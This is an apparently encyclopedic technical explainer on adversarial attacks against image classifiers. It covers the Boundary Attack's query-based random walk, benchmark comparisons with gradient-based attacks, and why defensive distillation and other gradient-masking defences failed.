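If the noise is equally strong in all directions, both eigenvalues are 1. The paper's face images have 37,632 pixel values, and its attack sets $\sigma$ to 1% of the current distance. At those values, the theorem bounds the success rate at one in 35,000 draws.

The theorem assumes that the noise covers every pixel value and varies in every direction. The proof replaces the squared length of the noise with its average, which is accurate only for large $N$. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of a large deviation using only the variance. The proof also leaves out the test of whether the new image is adversarial, which can only lower the chance further.

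Dong and colleagues conclude that one success takes on the order of $N^2$ draws. For noise of a fixed relative size, that estimate is far too low, because Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound. In the face example, the noise is 1.94 times as long as the distance to the original. A nearly perpendicular move of that length ends more than twice as far from the original as it started, and no feasible number of draws will produce a success. For very small noise, the theorem's bound is trivial, since its right-hand side reaches 1 once $\sigma$ falls to $2d/N$.

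Research on evolution strategies, search methods that make random changes and keep the ones that help, gives a sharper result. *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers, 2018) shows that for large $N$ the chance of coming closer approaches the probability that $Z$ is below $-N\sigma/2d$. This is 16% at $\sigma = 2d/N$ and rises towards 50% as the noise shrinks. Tiny unbiased steps therefore often bring the image closer, but each covers only a fraction of the distance, and that fraction shrinks like $1/N$. The paper also proves that a simple evolution strategy whose only goal is to approach a fixed point needs a number of steps proportional to $N$.

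The attacker has the original image, so the Boundary Attack can step straight toward it. But the attacker doesn't know the decision boundary's orientation, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to the useful direction there too.

### The speed of the walk on a flat boundary

Neither Brendel and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues calculate how fast the walk should go. The calculation below is this reference's own and covers the simplest case, a flat boundary with the current image exactly on it. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the line to the original and the perpendicular to the boundary. At $\theta = 0$, the current image is the nearest point of the boundary to the original. At 45 degrees, the boundary slants relative to that line, and closer adversarial images lie to one side.

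Exactly one sideways direction leads most directly into the adversarial region. A random sideways move of length $\delta d$ covers a distance $\delta d Z/\sqrt{N}$ along it, and each unit of that distance takes the image $\sin\theta$ deeper into the region. Projecting the image back onto the sphere around the original then moves it inward by about $\delta^2 d/2$, and the inward step adds $\epsilon d$. Each unit of inward movement costs $\cos\theta$ of depth. The proposal is adversarial if the gain covers the cost. After dividing by $d\cos\theta$, the condition is

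$$\delta \tan\theta \, \frac{Z}{\sqrt{N}} \ge \epsilon + \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

An accepted proposal shrinks the distance by the fraction $\epsilon$, so the average progress per proposal is $\epsilon$ times the chance of acceptance. To find the best step sizes, write $\delta = a\tan\theta/\sqrt{N}$ and $\epsilon = b\tan^2\theta/N$. The condition becomes $Z \ge b/a + a/2$. For a given $b$, the right-hand side is smallest at $a = \sqrt{2b}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2b}$. What remains is to maximise $b$ times the probability that $Z$ exceeds $\sqrt{2b}$, and the maximum lies at $b \approx 0.71$ and $a \approx 1.19$. The attack then accepts about 12% of proposals, and the average proposal shrinks the distance by the fraction

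$$0.083 \, \frac{\tan^2\theta}{N}$$

The factor $1/N$ is the product of two factors of $1/\sqrt{N}$. A random sideways move makes only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ as much progress as a well-aimed one of the same length. The move must also be shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, or the loss $\delta^2/2$ would exceed this small gain.

For the 224 × 224 image and an angle of 45 degrees, the best $\delta$ is about 0.003 and the best $\epsilon$ is under five millionths. If the angle stayed at 45 degrees, halving the distance would take about 1.3 million proposals. It would take about 51,000 for $N$ = 6,075, the size of the space in which Dong and colleagues draw their noise, a grid of 45 × 45 colour pixels that they enlarge to fit the image. At the best step sizes, 28% of orthogonal steps succeed and require a second query, which raises the totals to about 1.6 million and 65,000 queries.

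Better tuning cannot change this by much. The Boundary Attack's rule for $\delta$ targets a success rate above 28%. If 40% of orthogonal steps succeeded, and half of the inward steps that followed those successes also succeeded, the constant would be 0.060 instead of 0.083.

If the boundary really is flat, the angle $\theta$ shrinks as the walk approaches the nearest point, because the line to the original turns towards the perpendicular. From 45 degrees, the distance can fall by only 29% before $\theta$ reaches zero. The walk halves $\sin\theta$, rather than the distance, every 1.3 million proposals. The table applies this rate to a walk that starts ten times as far from the original as the nearest boundary point and always uses the best step sizes.

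| Distance reached, as a multiple of the shortest possible | Proposals for $N$ = 150,528 | Proposals for $N$ = 6,075 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28,000 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 million | 64,000 |
| 1.01 | 3.6 million | 140,000 |

Most of the reduction in distance happens early, when the angle is wide. Brendel and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tracked the distance for twelve images. Comparatively few queries made the perturbation almost imperceptible, and the rest refined it. Their average of 1.2 million queries for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, is also of the same order of magnitude as the estimates in the table. The agreement is only rough, since nobody knows the angles and curvatures along those walks.

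In this formula, the best $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\tan^2\theta$, so it approaches zero as the line to the original becomes perpendicular to the boundary. A shrinking $\epsilon$ therefore signals convergence. For a 224 × 224 image, the best $\epsilon$ falls to the later Foolbox version's limit of $10^{-7}$ when the line is about 8 degrees from perpendicular. If the boundary is flat, the image is then 1% further from the original than necessary.

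### How curved boundaries change the speed

Real decision boundaries curve, but for the walk they only have to be nearly flat over the length of one sideways move. A random move has almost no component along any particular direction, so its effect depends on the boundary's average curvature over thousands of directions. If the adversarial region bulges towards the original, sideways moves leave the region more often. When the bulge has average curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by its radius), the term $\delta^2/2$ in the condition above is multiplied by $1 + \kappa d/\cos\theta$, and the best speed is divided by the same factor. At 45 degrees, a bulge whose radius equals the current distance makes the walk 2.4 times slower. A boundary that curves the other way, around the original, makes it faster.

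Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the point nearest each of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images. For both networks they tested, the boundary was almost flat along the large majority of directions and strongly curved along a few. This helps a random walk, because a random step usually moves little along the few curved directions.

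*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, which are less favourable to the walk. At every boundary point examined on CIFAR-10 networks, the boundary curved towards the image along some directions and away from it along others. Near the images, the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tended, on average, to curve away, so that the wrong-label region bulged towards the image, which slows the walk. Curvature was much smaller along random directions than along the directions in which the boundary lay closest. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the boundary flatter.

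*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) seems to conclude the opposite, that trained networks' boundaries are far from linear and no flat surface could approximate them. Its evidence is plots of a network's output along straight lines on which a flat boundary would have kept the score at 0.5. A boundary can fail that test over long, specially chosen lines and still be effectively flat for a random step that covers 0.3% of the distance.

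Treating the boundary as flat is least accurate for targeted attacks. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) reports low curvature for untargeted attacks on common classifiers and often higher curvature for targeted ones, whose adversarial region can be narrow. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimates the curvature from labels alone. For targeted attacks on ImageNet networks, the average logarithm of its estimates was between 3.2 and 3.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and never exceeded 2.4 for six versions hardened against attack. These estimates measure curvature in a single plane containing the line to the original, so they don't give the average that governs a random step. They suggest, though, that a targeted walk has less room to move on an ordinary network than on a hardened one.

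### Where the walk stops

At a boundary point that is nearer to the original than all neighbouring boundary points, the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Then $\tan\theta = 0$, so the left-hand side of the condition is zero for every draw and every proposal fails, however small the step. On a flat boundary this point is the nearest one overall, but a curved boundary may have several such points, called local minima, and the walk stops at whichever it reaches.

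The ten runs by Brendel and colleagues ended in two places, which were probably two such minima. Both were about equally far from the original, so the starting point seems to matter little, but this evidence comes from one image. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that the random walk is not guaranteed to converge.

The distances may be similar because an ordinarily trained network has a boundary close to the original image in many directions. Paiton and colleagues searched for close boundary points in mutually perpendicular directions. In each of the first ten directions, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 fooled the ordinarily trained network on every test image. If nearby boundary points are that common, a walk that misses the nearest one may still end close to the original.

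The walk can also stall without reaching a local minimum. For example, the boundary might curve tightly around the original along three directions and be flat along thousands of others. Closer adversarial images would exist along those three directions, but a random sideways move has almost no component along them, so nearly all proposals would fail. The attack would shrink $\epsilon$ in response, as it does at a local minimum, so the attacker couldn't tell from the failures which case it was.

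### Fewer dimensions or better aim

Instead of walking slowly, an attacker could keep drawing random directions until one happened to point the right way. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many draws are enough to find a direction with a given alignment to the gradient, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. For a 32 × 32 colour image, they put it at about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ for an even chance of a direction with a cosine of 0.1, which is still 84 degrees away from the gradient. This is far more than necessary. From the bell curve above, about 50 million draws should be enough, but that is still too many queries to be practical. The random walk needs far fewer because it accumulates many tiny gains.

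The walk's speed is proportional to $1/N$, so drawing the noise in a smaller space of $m$ dimensions can make it faster, but only if the space is well chosen. Let $f$ be the share of the useful sideways direction, measured by squared length, that lies inside the smaller space. The speed is then proportional to $f/m$ instead of $1/N$. A randomly chosen space contains a share of about $m/N$, which leaves the speed unchanged. The figure of 51,000 proposals for 6,075 dimensions is based on $f = 1$, and it would double if the space held only half of the useful direction.

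A smaller space can also exclude the best adversarial images. Dong and colleagues compared grids from 15 × 15 to the full 112 × 112 pixels and found that their attack converged faster on smaller grids but left relatively large perturbations on the smallest. They chose 45 × 45 as a compromise.

The other remedy is to aim the sideways moves. Suppose an attacker can guess a direction whose cosine with the most useful one is 0.1. At 45 degrees on a flat boundary, one well-sized step along it shrinks the distance by about 0.5%. On a 224 × 224 image, the same gain would take an average of 9,000 random proposals. After that step, the same guess yields no further gain, so the attacker needs a new one. Brunner and colleagues draw guesses from image frequencies, regional masks and the gradients of surrogate models, while Dong and colleagues learn from past successful proposals.

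## How did the Boundary Attack compare with attacks that read gradients?

An attacker who can read gradients doesn't have to guess which way to change an input, so gradient-based attacks are the natural baseline for a random walk. Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three of them.

### The benchmark of 2017

Brendel and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST (28 × 28 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using the small convolutional networks on which Carlini and Wagner had evaluated their own attack. For ImageNet, they used 250 images and three pretrained networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The score is the median MSE, so lower is better.

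The simplest gradient-based attack in the comparison was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), run with the smallest step that changed the label. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini & Wagner attack takes thousands of small gradient steps to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for keeping the correct label.

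| Untargeted attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

The Boundary Attack found the smallest perturbations on CIFAR-10 and the second smallest everywhere else. The gaps between attacks look wider in MSE than in distance, because MSE is a squared measure. On VGG-19, for example, the Boundary Attack's median distance was about 29% shorter than Carlini & Wagner's and 24% longer than DeepFool's. Its typical change per pixel value was about 15 grey levels on MNIST, 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on VGG-19.

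The Carlini & Wagner attack still found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack in the targeted test. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the target was the next class, so a 3 had to be classified as a 4, and on VGG-19 it was a random class.

| Targeted attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁵) | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini & Wagner | 4.8 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.5 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

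In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack ended 16% further from the original image than Carlini & Wagner on MNIST, 5% further on CIFAR-10 and 32% further on VGG-19. The gap may be widest on VGG-19, which has 1,000 classes, because targeted walks must stay inside narrower, more curved regions.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

A small perturbation proves that the network is fragile, but an attack may find only large ones because it searched badly. An attacker who can read gradients can also run the Boundary Attack, so gradient access can never increase the smallest perturbation an attacker could find. Wherever the Boundary Attack found a smaller perturbation than Carlini & Wagner's gradient attack, the gradient attack had therefore not found the smallest one.

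The Carlini & Wagner attack probably did worse because Brendel and colleagues left all its settings at their defaults. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues tried up to 96 settings of that attack on each image, with five repetitions of each. Moving its step size a factor of ten away from the best value made its results almost 50% worse. After tuning, its median L2 distance on ResNet-50 was 0.14. The 2017 scores convert to 0.18 for the untuned attack and 0.12 for the Boundary Attack. The two tests used different images, so small differences mean little, but tuning clearly closed most of the gap.

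FGSM's scores on three quite different ImageNet networks are almost identical, and all three correspond to moving every pixel value by about one thousandth of the range. The search for the smallest step probably went no finer than that, in which case the table overstates the perturbations FGSM needs on ImageNet. FGSM is also at a disadvantage under any L2 score because it changes every pixel value by the same amount, whether or not that value affects the prediction.

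These caveats don't undermine the main finding that an attacker who sees only labels can get about as close to the original image as one who sees the whole model. But they make the Boundary Attack's wins over the Carlini & Wagner attack weak evidence that its random walk was better at minimising that distance.

### The price: 1.2 million queries

To compare costs, Brendel and colleagues counted passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images.

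| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | about 37 |
| Carlini & Wagner | about 16,000 | about 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | about 1,200,000 | 0 |

Counting forward and backward passes equally, the Boundary Attack needed about 37 times as many passes as Carlini & Wagner and 27,000 times as many as DeepFool, which also found smaller perturbations on this network. Someone with full access to an ordinary network therefore has no reason to use it. The Boundary Attack is worth using when gradients are unavailable, as with the commercial Clarifai services that it also fooled, or useless, as on the distilled networks where FGSM failed.

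The Boundary Attack's average of 1.2 million queries is less excessive than it sounds. A backward pass through ResNet-50 returns 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, while a query in an untargeted attack returns only a yes or no. The 1.2 million queries therefore come to about eight yes-or-no answers per pixel value.

The 2019 paper's attack keeps the plan of the Boundary Attack, but at each point it computes the gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and uses it to calculate the best step of a given size. On L2 distances it generally came close to convergence in 10 to 20 queries, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass, whereas Carlini & Wagner often needed several hundred. The Boundary Attack is therefore slow because it chooses its sideways steps without knowing the boundary's orientation, not because it takes a long route.

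Following the boundary was even an advantage on some networks trained to resist attack. On one such MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues reached a median distance of 1.15 in 2019, compared with 3.24 for the tuned Carlini & Wagner attack. They suggest that attacks that start near the original image can get stuck where the gradient is uninformative, and that the gradient is more reliable close to the boundary.

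### Convergence and a usable result

The walk takes 1.2 million queries to converge, but it produces a picture that looks right to a person much earlier, and such a picture is usually what an attacker wants. People often mistake the 1.2 million figure for the number of queries needed to fool a model.

The clearest example in the 2017 paper is a targeted attack that starts with a photograph of a dalmatian and moves towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image looks to people like a cat with no trace of the dog, but the model still labels it "dalmatian". At ten queries a second, 10,000 queries take 17 minutes and 1.2 million take 33 hours.

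But this is one image, and the researchers judged it themselves without testing human viewers. A picture that is plainly a cat may still carry visible noise, so "looks like the original" and "shows no visible change" are different thresholds, and reaching them takes different numbers of queries. For example, Brunner and colleagues' limit for a successful attack allows a perturbation about 93 times as long, relative to image size, as the median perturbation the walk converged to on VGG-19.

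Measuring a network's robustness requires the converged distance. An attacker can stop as soon as the image looks enough like the original, and often should, because a fully converged image may no longer fool the network after it is saved.

Ordinary image files store grey levels as whole numbers, so if the original's values are whole numbers, rounding erases a typical change of 0.14 of a level, as on VGG-19. At that MSE, a file could differ from the original by one grey level in only about 2,800 of its 150,528 values. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports the effect of rounding on a variant of HopSkipJumpAttack, a later label-only method whose results also lie on the decision boundary. After 360 queries per image, ResNet-50 still classified 37.9% of the attacked images correctly. That figure rose to 45.2% with more queries, because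 the images moved closer to the originals and many returned to the correct class when saved in the usual 8-bit format.

An attacker can avoid this by rounding each proposal before sending it, and must do so if the service accepts only ordinary image files. The walk then has to stop farther from the original image, because rounding erases its smallest steps.

### What has replaced this benchmark?

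The 2017 tables are now mainly of historical interest, because FGSM and DeepFool are no longer serious measures of robustness and VGG-19 and Inception-v3 are old networks. ResNet-50 is still used as an undefended baseline.

*AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough comparison of gradient attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, and recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100 if it matches that minimum on every image, and loses points the more its perturbations exceed it.

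On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, under the L2 distance, the best attacks scored 98 to 99, including DDN, which adjusts the direction and length of the perturbation separately. Carlini & Wagner scored 96, DeepFool 67 and FGSM 45. In a 2017 comparison on CIFAR-10, DeepFool had beaten Carlini & Wagner. The reversal supports the suspicion that the older comparison underrated Carlini & Wagner.

The same attack can also score very differently in different software. The Carlini & Wagner attack's scores on that network ranged from 65 to 96 depending on the library. Foolbox's version of the 2019 boundary-following attack scored 26.5 and fooled the network on 5.4% of images, roughly the share the network misclassifies without any attack. This version made no backward passes on average, so it evidently never got past its search for a starting image, and its low score doesn't show how well the method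 works.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) identify three recurring faults in published comparisons: mismatched models and metrics, unchecked re-implementations and unequal computing budgets. The 2017 benchmark has the last fault, since its budgets ranged from 44 to 1.2 million passes. *AttackBench* doesn't show how the Boundary Attack would compare on equal terms, because it covers only attacks that use gradients.

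*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which researchers now mostly use to measure a network's robustness. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a maximum perturbation size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, reads scores but no gradients. Some networks completely resist one kind of attack but fail against another. This problem also motivated the Boundary Attack, and AutoAttack guards against it by combining different kinds of attack.

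The usual measure has also changed. The 2017 benchmark measured how small a perturbation could be and still fool a network, whereas AutoAttack is normally used to measure how many images a network still classifies correctly when the perturbation has a fixed maximum size. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened networks, works this way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its models. The 20 tested on CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 kept an average accuracy of 76%. The Boundary Attack fooled the 2017 benchmark's CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation of 0.13 or less for half the images.

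Hardened ImageNet networks now often use newer designs such as Swin, XCiT and ConvNeXt. The usual test lets each pixel value change by at most 4/255, or four grey levels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one ConvNeXt model gets 75.0% of unaltered images right and 53.6% under AutoAttack. It also reports that a hardened Wide ResNet kept 48.4% accuracy against PGD alone but 42.4% against AutoAttack, so testing with a single attack can overstate robustness.

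Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) built *BlackboxBench*, a common benchmark for black-box attacks. They put 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks into one code base and ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet.

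## Why did hiding scores and gradients fail as a defence?

The gradient-based attacks in the 2017 benchmark had full access to the networks. A defender can instead return labels without scores, or build a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues, who trained surrogates on a service's labels, called this type of defence gradient masking. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and so has no gradient to follow. A masked gradient in a neural network may be tiny, point in the wrong direction or be too noisy to use, according to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018).

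### Why hiding looked like protection

Early arguments for withholding confidence scores were about preventing model theft. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that an attacker could copy a simple hosted model by solving equations. A logistic regression model multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the sum into a probability, so every score gives one equation in the unknown weights. For a model with 40 features, 41 queries are enough. Dropping the scores was the obvious remedy, and the paper acknowledges that its attacks may suggest that "returning only labels would be safer".

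The same paper tested withholding scores and found it only partly effective. Copying a linear model from labels alone took about 50 times as many queries for two classes and about 100 times as many for several classes, but it still worked. For small neural networks with about a thousand parameters, an average of 108,200 label-only queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs. Rounding scores to four or five decimal places did not hinder the copying of models with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but the rounded scores were still far more useful to the attacker than labels.

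Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The best defense is a good offense*, proposed falsifying the returned probabilities very slightly instead of hiding them, in a way that spoils the training of a surrogate but doesn't affect ordinary users.

Hiding scores and gradients looked like a defence because existing attacks failed against it. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues described an obstacle to each of the three familiar kinds of attack. Non-differentiable parts or saturated units in a network stop gradient-based attacks. Random elements spoil the numerical gradient estimates of score-based attacks, as do training methods that keep scores nearly constant around each image. Defenders could resist transfer attacks by adding adversarial examples made on several other models to the training data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that this made networks much more resistant to every transferred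 attack tested, and the method did very well in a public competition that year.

Some researchers doubted early on that hiding scores and gradients would be enough. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) warned that a defence would fail against transfer attacks if it only disrupted the attacker's methods and left the model's wrong predictions in place.

### Defensive distillation, step by step

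The best-known masking defence was designed to make networks less sensitive to small changes in the input, not to hide anything. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted distillation, a technique for training a small network on the outputs of a large one.

The method depends on the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns a list of raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ (the logits) into probabilities. Distillation adds a number $T$, called the temperature:

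$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An ordinary network has $T = 1$. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps.

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image. An untidy 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the labels, at the same temperature.
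4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

The designers argued that training on probabilities helps a network learn how the classes resemble each other and keeps it from becoming overconfident. They also showed that, for given logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of every probability. They expected the weights to retain this lower sensitivity after step 4, but noted that this needed more formal analysis.

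Training divides the network's logits by the temperature $T$, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. Step 4 then removes the division and leaves the large logits. For example, if an ordinary network gives an image of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 0, a distilled network that has learned the same probabilities at a temperature of 100 will give it logits of about 400, 200 and 0.

| | Cat | Dog | Bus |
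|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary network, probabilities at T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Distilled network, logits | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Distilled network, probabilities at T = 100 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Distilled network, probabilities at T = 1 | 100% | about 10⁻⁸⁵% | about 10⁻¹⁷²% |

Some attacks, such as FGSM, follow the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p_{cat}$. The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. For the ordinary network the three derivatives are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. For the distilled one they are all smaller than $10^{-86}$ in magnitude. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores all three as zero, and the gradient for every pixel is also zero. FGSM moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and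 the sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't change, however large the step.

Measurements fit this account. Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary digit classifier and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. The defence's designers had found that the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after distillation at that temperature, and for 8 without it.

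### Why the first tests were misleading

The designers took these tiny gradients as a sign of success, and their attack results supported this. Their attack finds the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, sets them to an extreme value, and fails if changing 112 of them is not enough. On MNIST it succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against the ordinary network. Against distilled networks it succeeded in 24.67% at a temperature of 5, 1.34% at 20 and 0.45% at 100. On CIFAR-10, distillation cut the rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. It lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 1.37 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

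In 2015, Papernot and colleagues correctly defined robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but they measured it with an attack that the defence had disabled. They reported that the share of MNIST pixels an attacker must change had risen from 1.55% to 14.08%. The attack could change at most 112 pixels, or 14.3% of the image, so the second figure probably reflects that limit more than the network's robustness.

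Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack in July 2016. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two other small changes. Against distilled networks, the repaired attack succeeded in 96.4% of targeted attempts and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented the attacks that became standard and reported that all of them succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

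The surrogate attack also got past the defence. Papernot and colleagues distilled digit classifiers at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and confirmed that FGSM failed when run directly on them. But when they ran FGSM on a surrogate trained on the classifiers' labels, the attack worked at every temperature. They explained that the surrogate was not distilled, so it still had the gradients the attack needed. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), some of the defence's designers agreed that attackers could now evade it, and they proposed a variant.

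### The test with labels alone

Distillation was already broken when Brendel and colleagues tested it in December 2017. Carlini and Wagner had needed the logits and an understanding of why the old attack failed, and the surrogate attack had needed a second network. Brendel and colleagues broke distillation with the same Boundary Attack they used on ordinary networks, giving it only the predicted label.

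| Median MSE of the perturbation | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

On MNIST, distillation made the median perturbation only 8% longer. On CIFAR-10, the median MSE more than doubled, though Brendel and colleagues describe the results as fairly similar. The median perturbation there became 52% longer, growing from 0.13 to 0.20, and the typical change per pixel value rose from 0.6 to 0.9 of a grey level.

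Part of this increase may be real, since the distilled network was trained separately and its boundary may lie somewhat further from the images. But two ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights also differ, so comparing one network with one other can't show whether distillation or the starting weights caused the difference. The walk may also have ended further from the closest adversarial point on the distilled network. Running the Carlini & Wagner attack on the logits of both networks would have helped settle the question.

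Even if the whole increase is real, it is far less protection than the early tests suggested. Half of the CIFAR-10 images still needed an average change of less than one grey level, which is too small to notice.

### Hidden outputs leave the boundary in place

The distance that matters to an attacker is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label:

$$D(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(x') \ne \text{label}(x)$$

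This definition doesn't include scores or gradients. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so every possible image keeps its label and $D$ stays the same. Rounding or withholding the scores doesn't change $D$ either, as long as the service still reports the same top label. The adversarial examples all still exist, and the defender has only made them harder to find. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) draws the same distinction between a robust model, whose boundary has moved outwards, and a masked one, whose gradient no longer points to an adversarial perturbation that still exists.

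A label-only attack is hard to stop by hiding outputs because it uses only the predicted label, which the service has to return. To obstruct it, a defender has to change the labels, for example by adding randomness, or detect the attacker's queries.

### Can a higher cost be protection enough?

A defender can accept all this and still hide the scores to make attacks slow and expensive, which is also how locks and passwords work. In 2016, according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, and a rival service, BigML, took about half a second to answer. At those rates, running the Boundary Attack to convergence with 1.2 million queries would cost $120 and take almost seven days if the queries were sent one at a time. An attacker who wants to get a single spam message delivered would not bother. According to the same paper, stealing a neural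 network using only labels was also unlikely to pay better than using the service honestly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reject this kind of reasoning. They argue that if two defences are otherwise equal, one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is right for the claims they examined, which concerned attackers who can run the model on their own computers as often as they like. It is less persuasive for a remote service that charges for each query and can cut a customer off. There the extra cost is real, though it is better described as a price than as robustness.

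Defenders can't rely on attacks being expensive, because they don't control how many queries an attacker needs. An attacker who will accept a picture that merely looks right can stop after perhaps 10,000 queries, which would have cost a dollar and taken 83 minutes. Later methods need far fewer. Attackers can also use the same queries to attack many images. Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates of digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google with 800 queries each, then made 10,000 adversarial digits from each surrogate without any further queries. Most of them fooled the hosted models, although the changes were plainly visible. Hiding scores also hurts honest customers who need to know how confident a prediction is.

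Researchers continue to design defences against attackers who read scores, including the recent *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). If such a defence leaves the labels unchanged, it can at most force the attacker to use as many queries as the best label-only attack needs.

### Repairing the gradient

Distillation was one of many defences that masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that their designers claimed could resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from how the defence is built. The paper distinguishes three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step isn't differentiable, stochastic gradients vary with random choices made at test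 time, and vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. An encoded CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 of the range. Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output as usual but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient, a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Their attack reduced accuracy to 1% at half that perturbation and to 0% at the full size.

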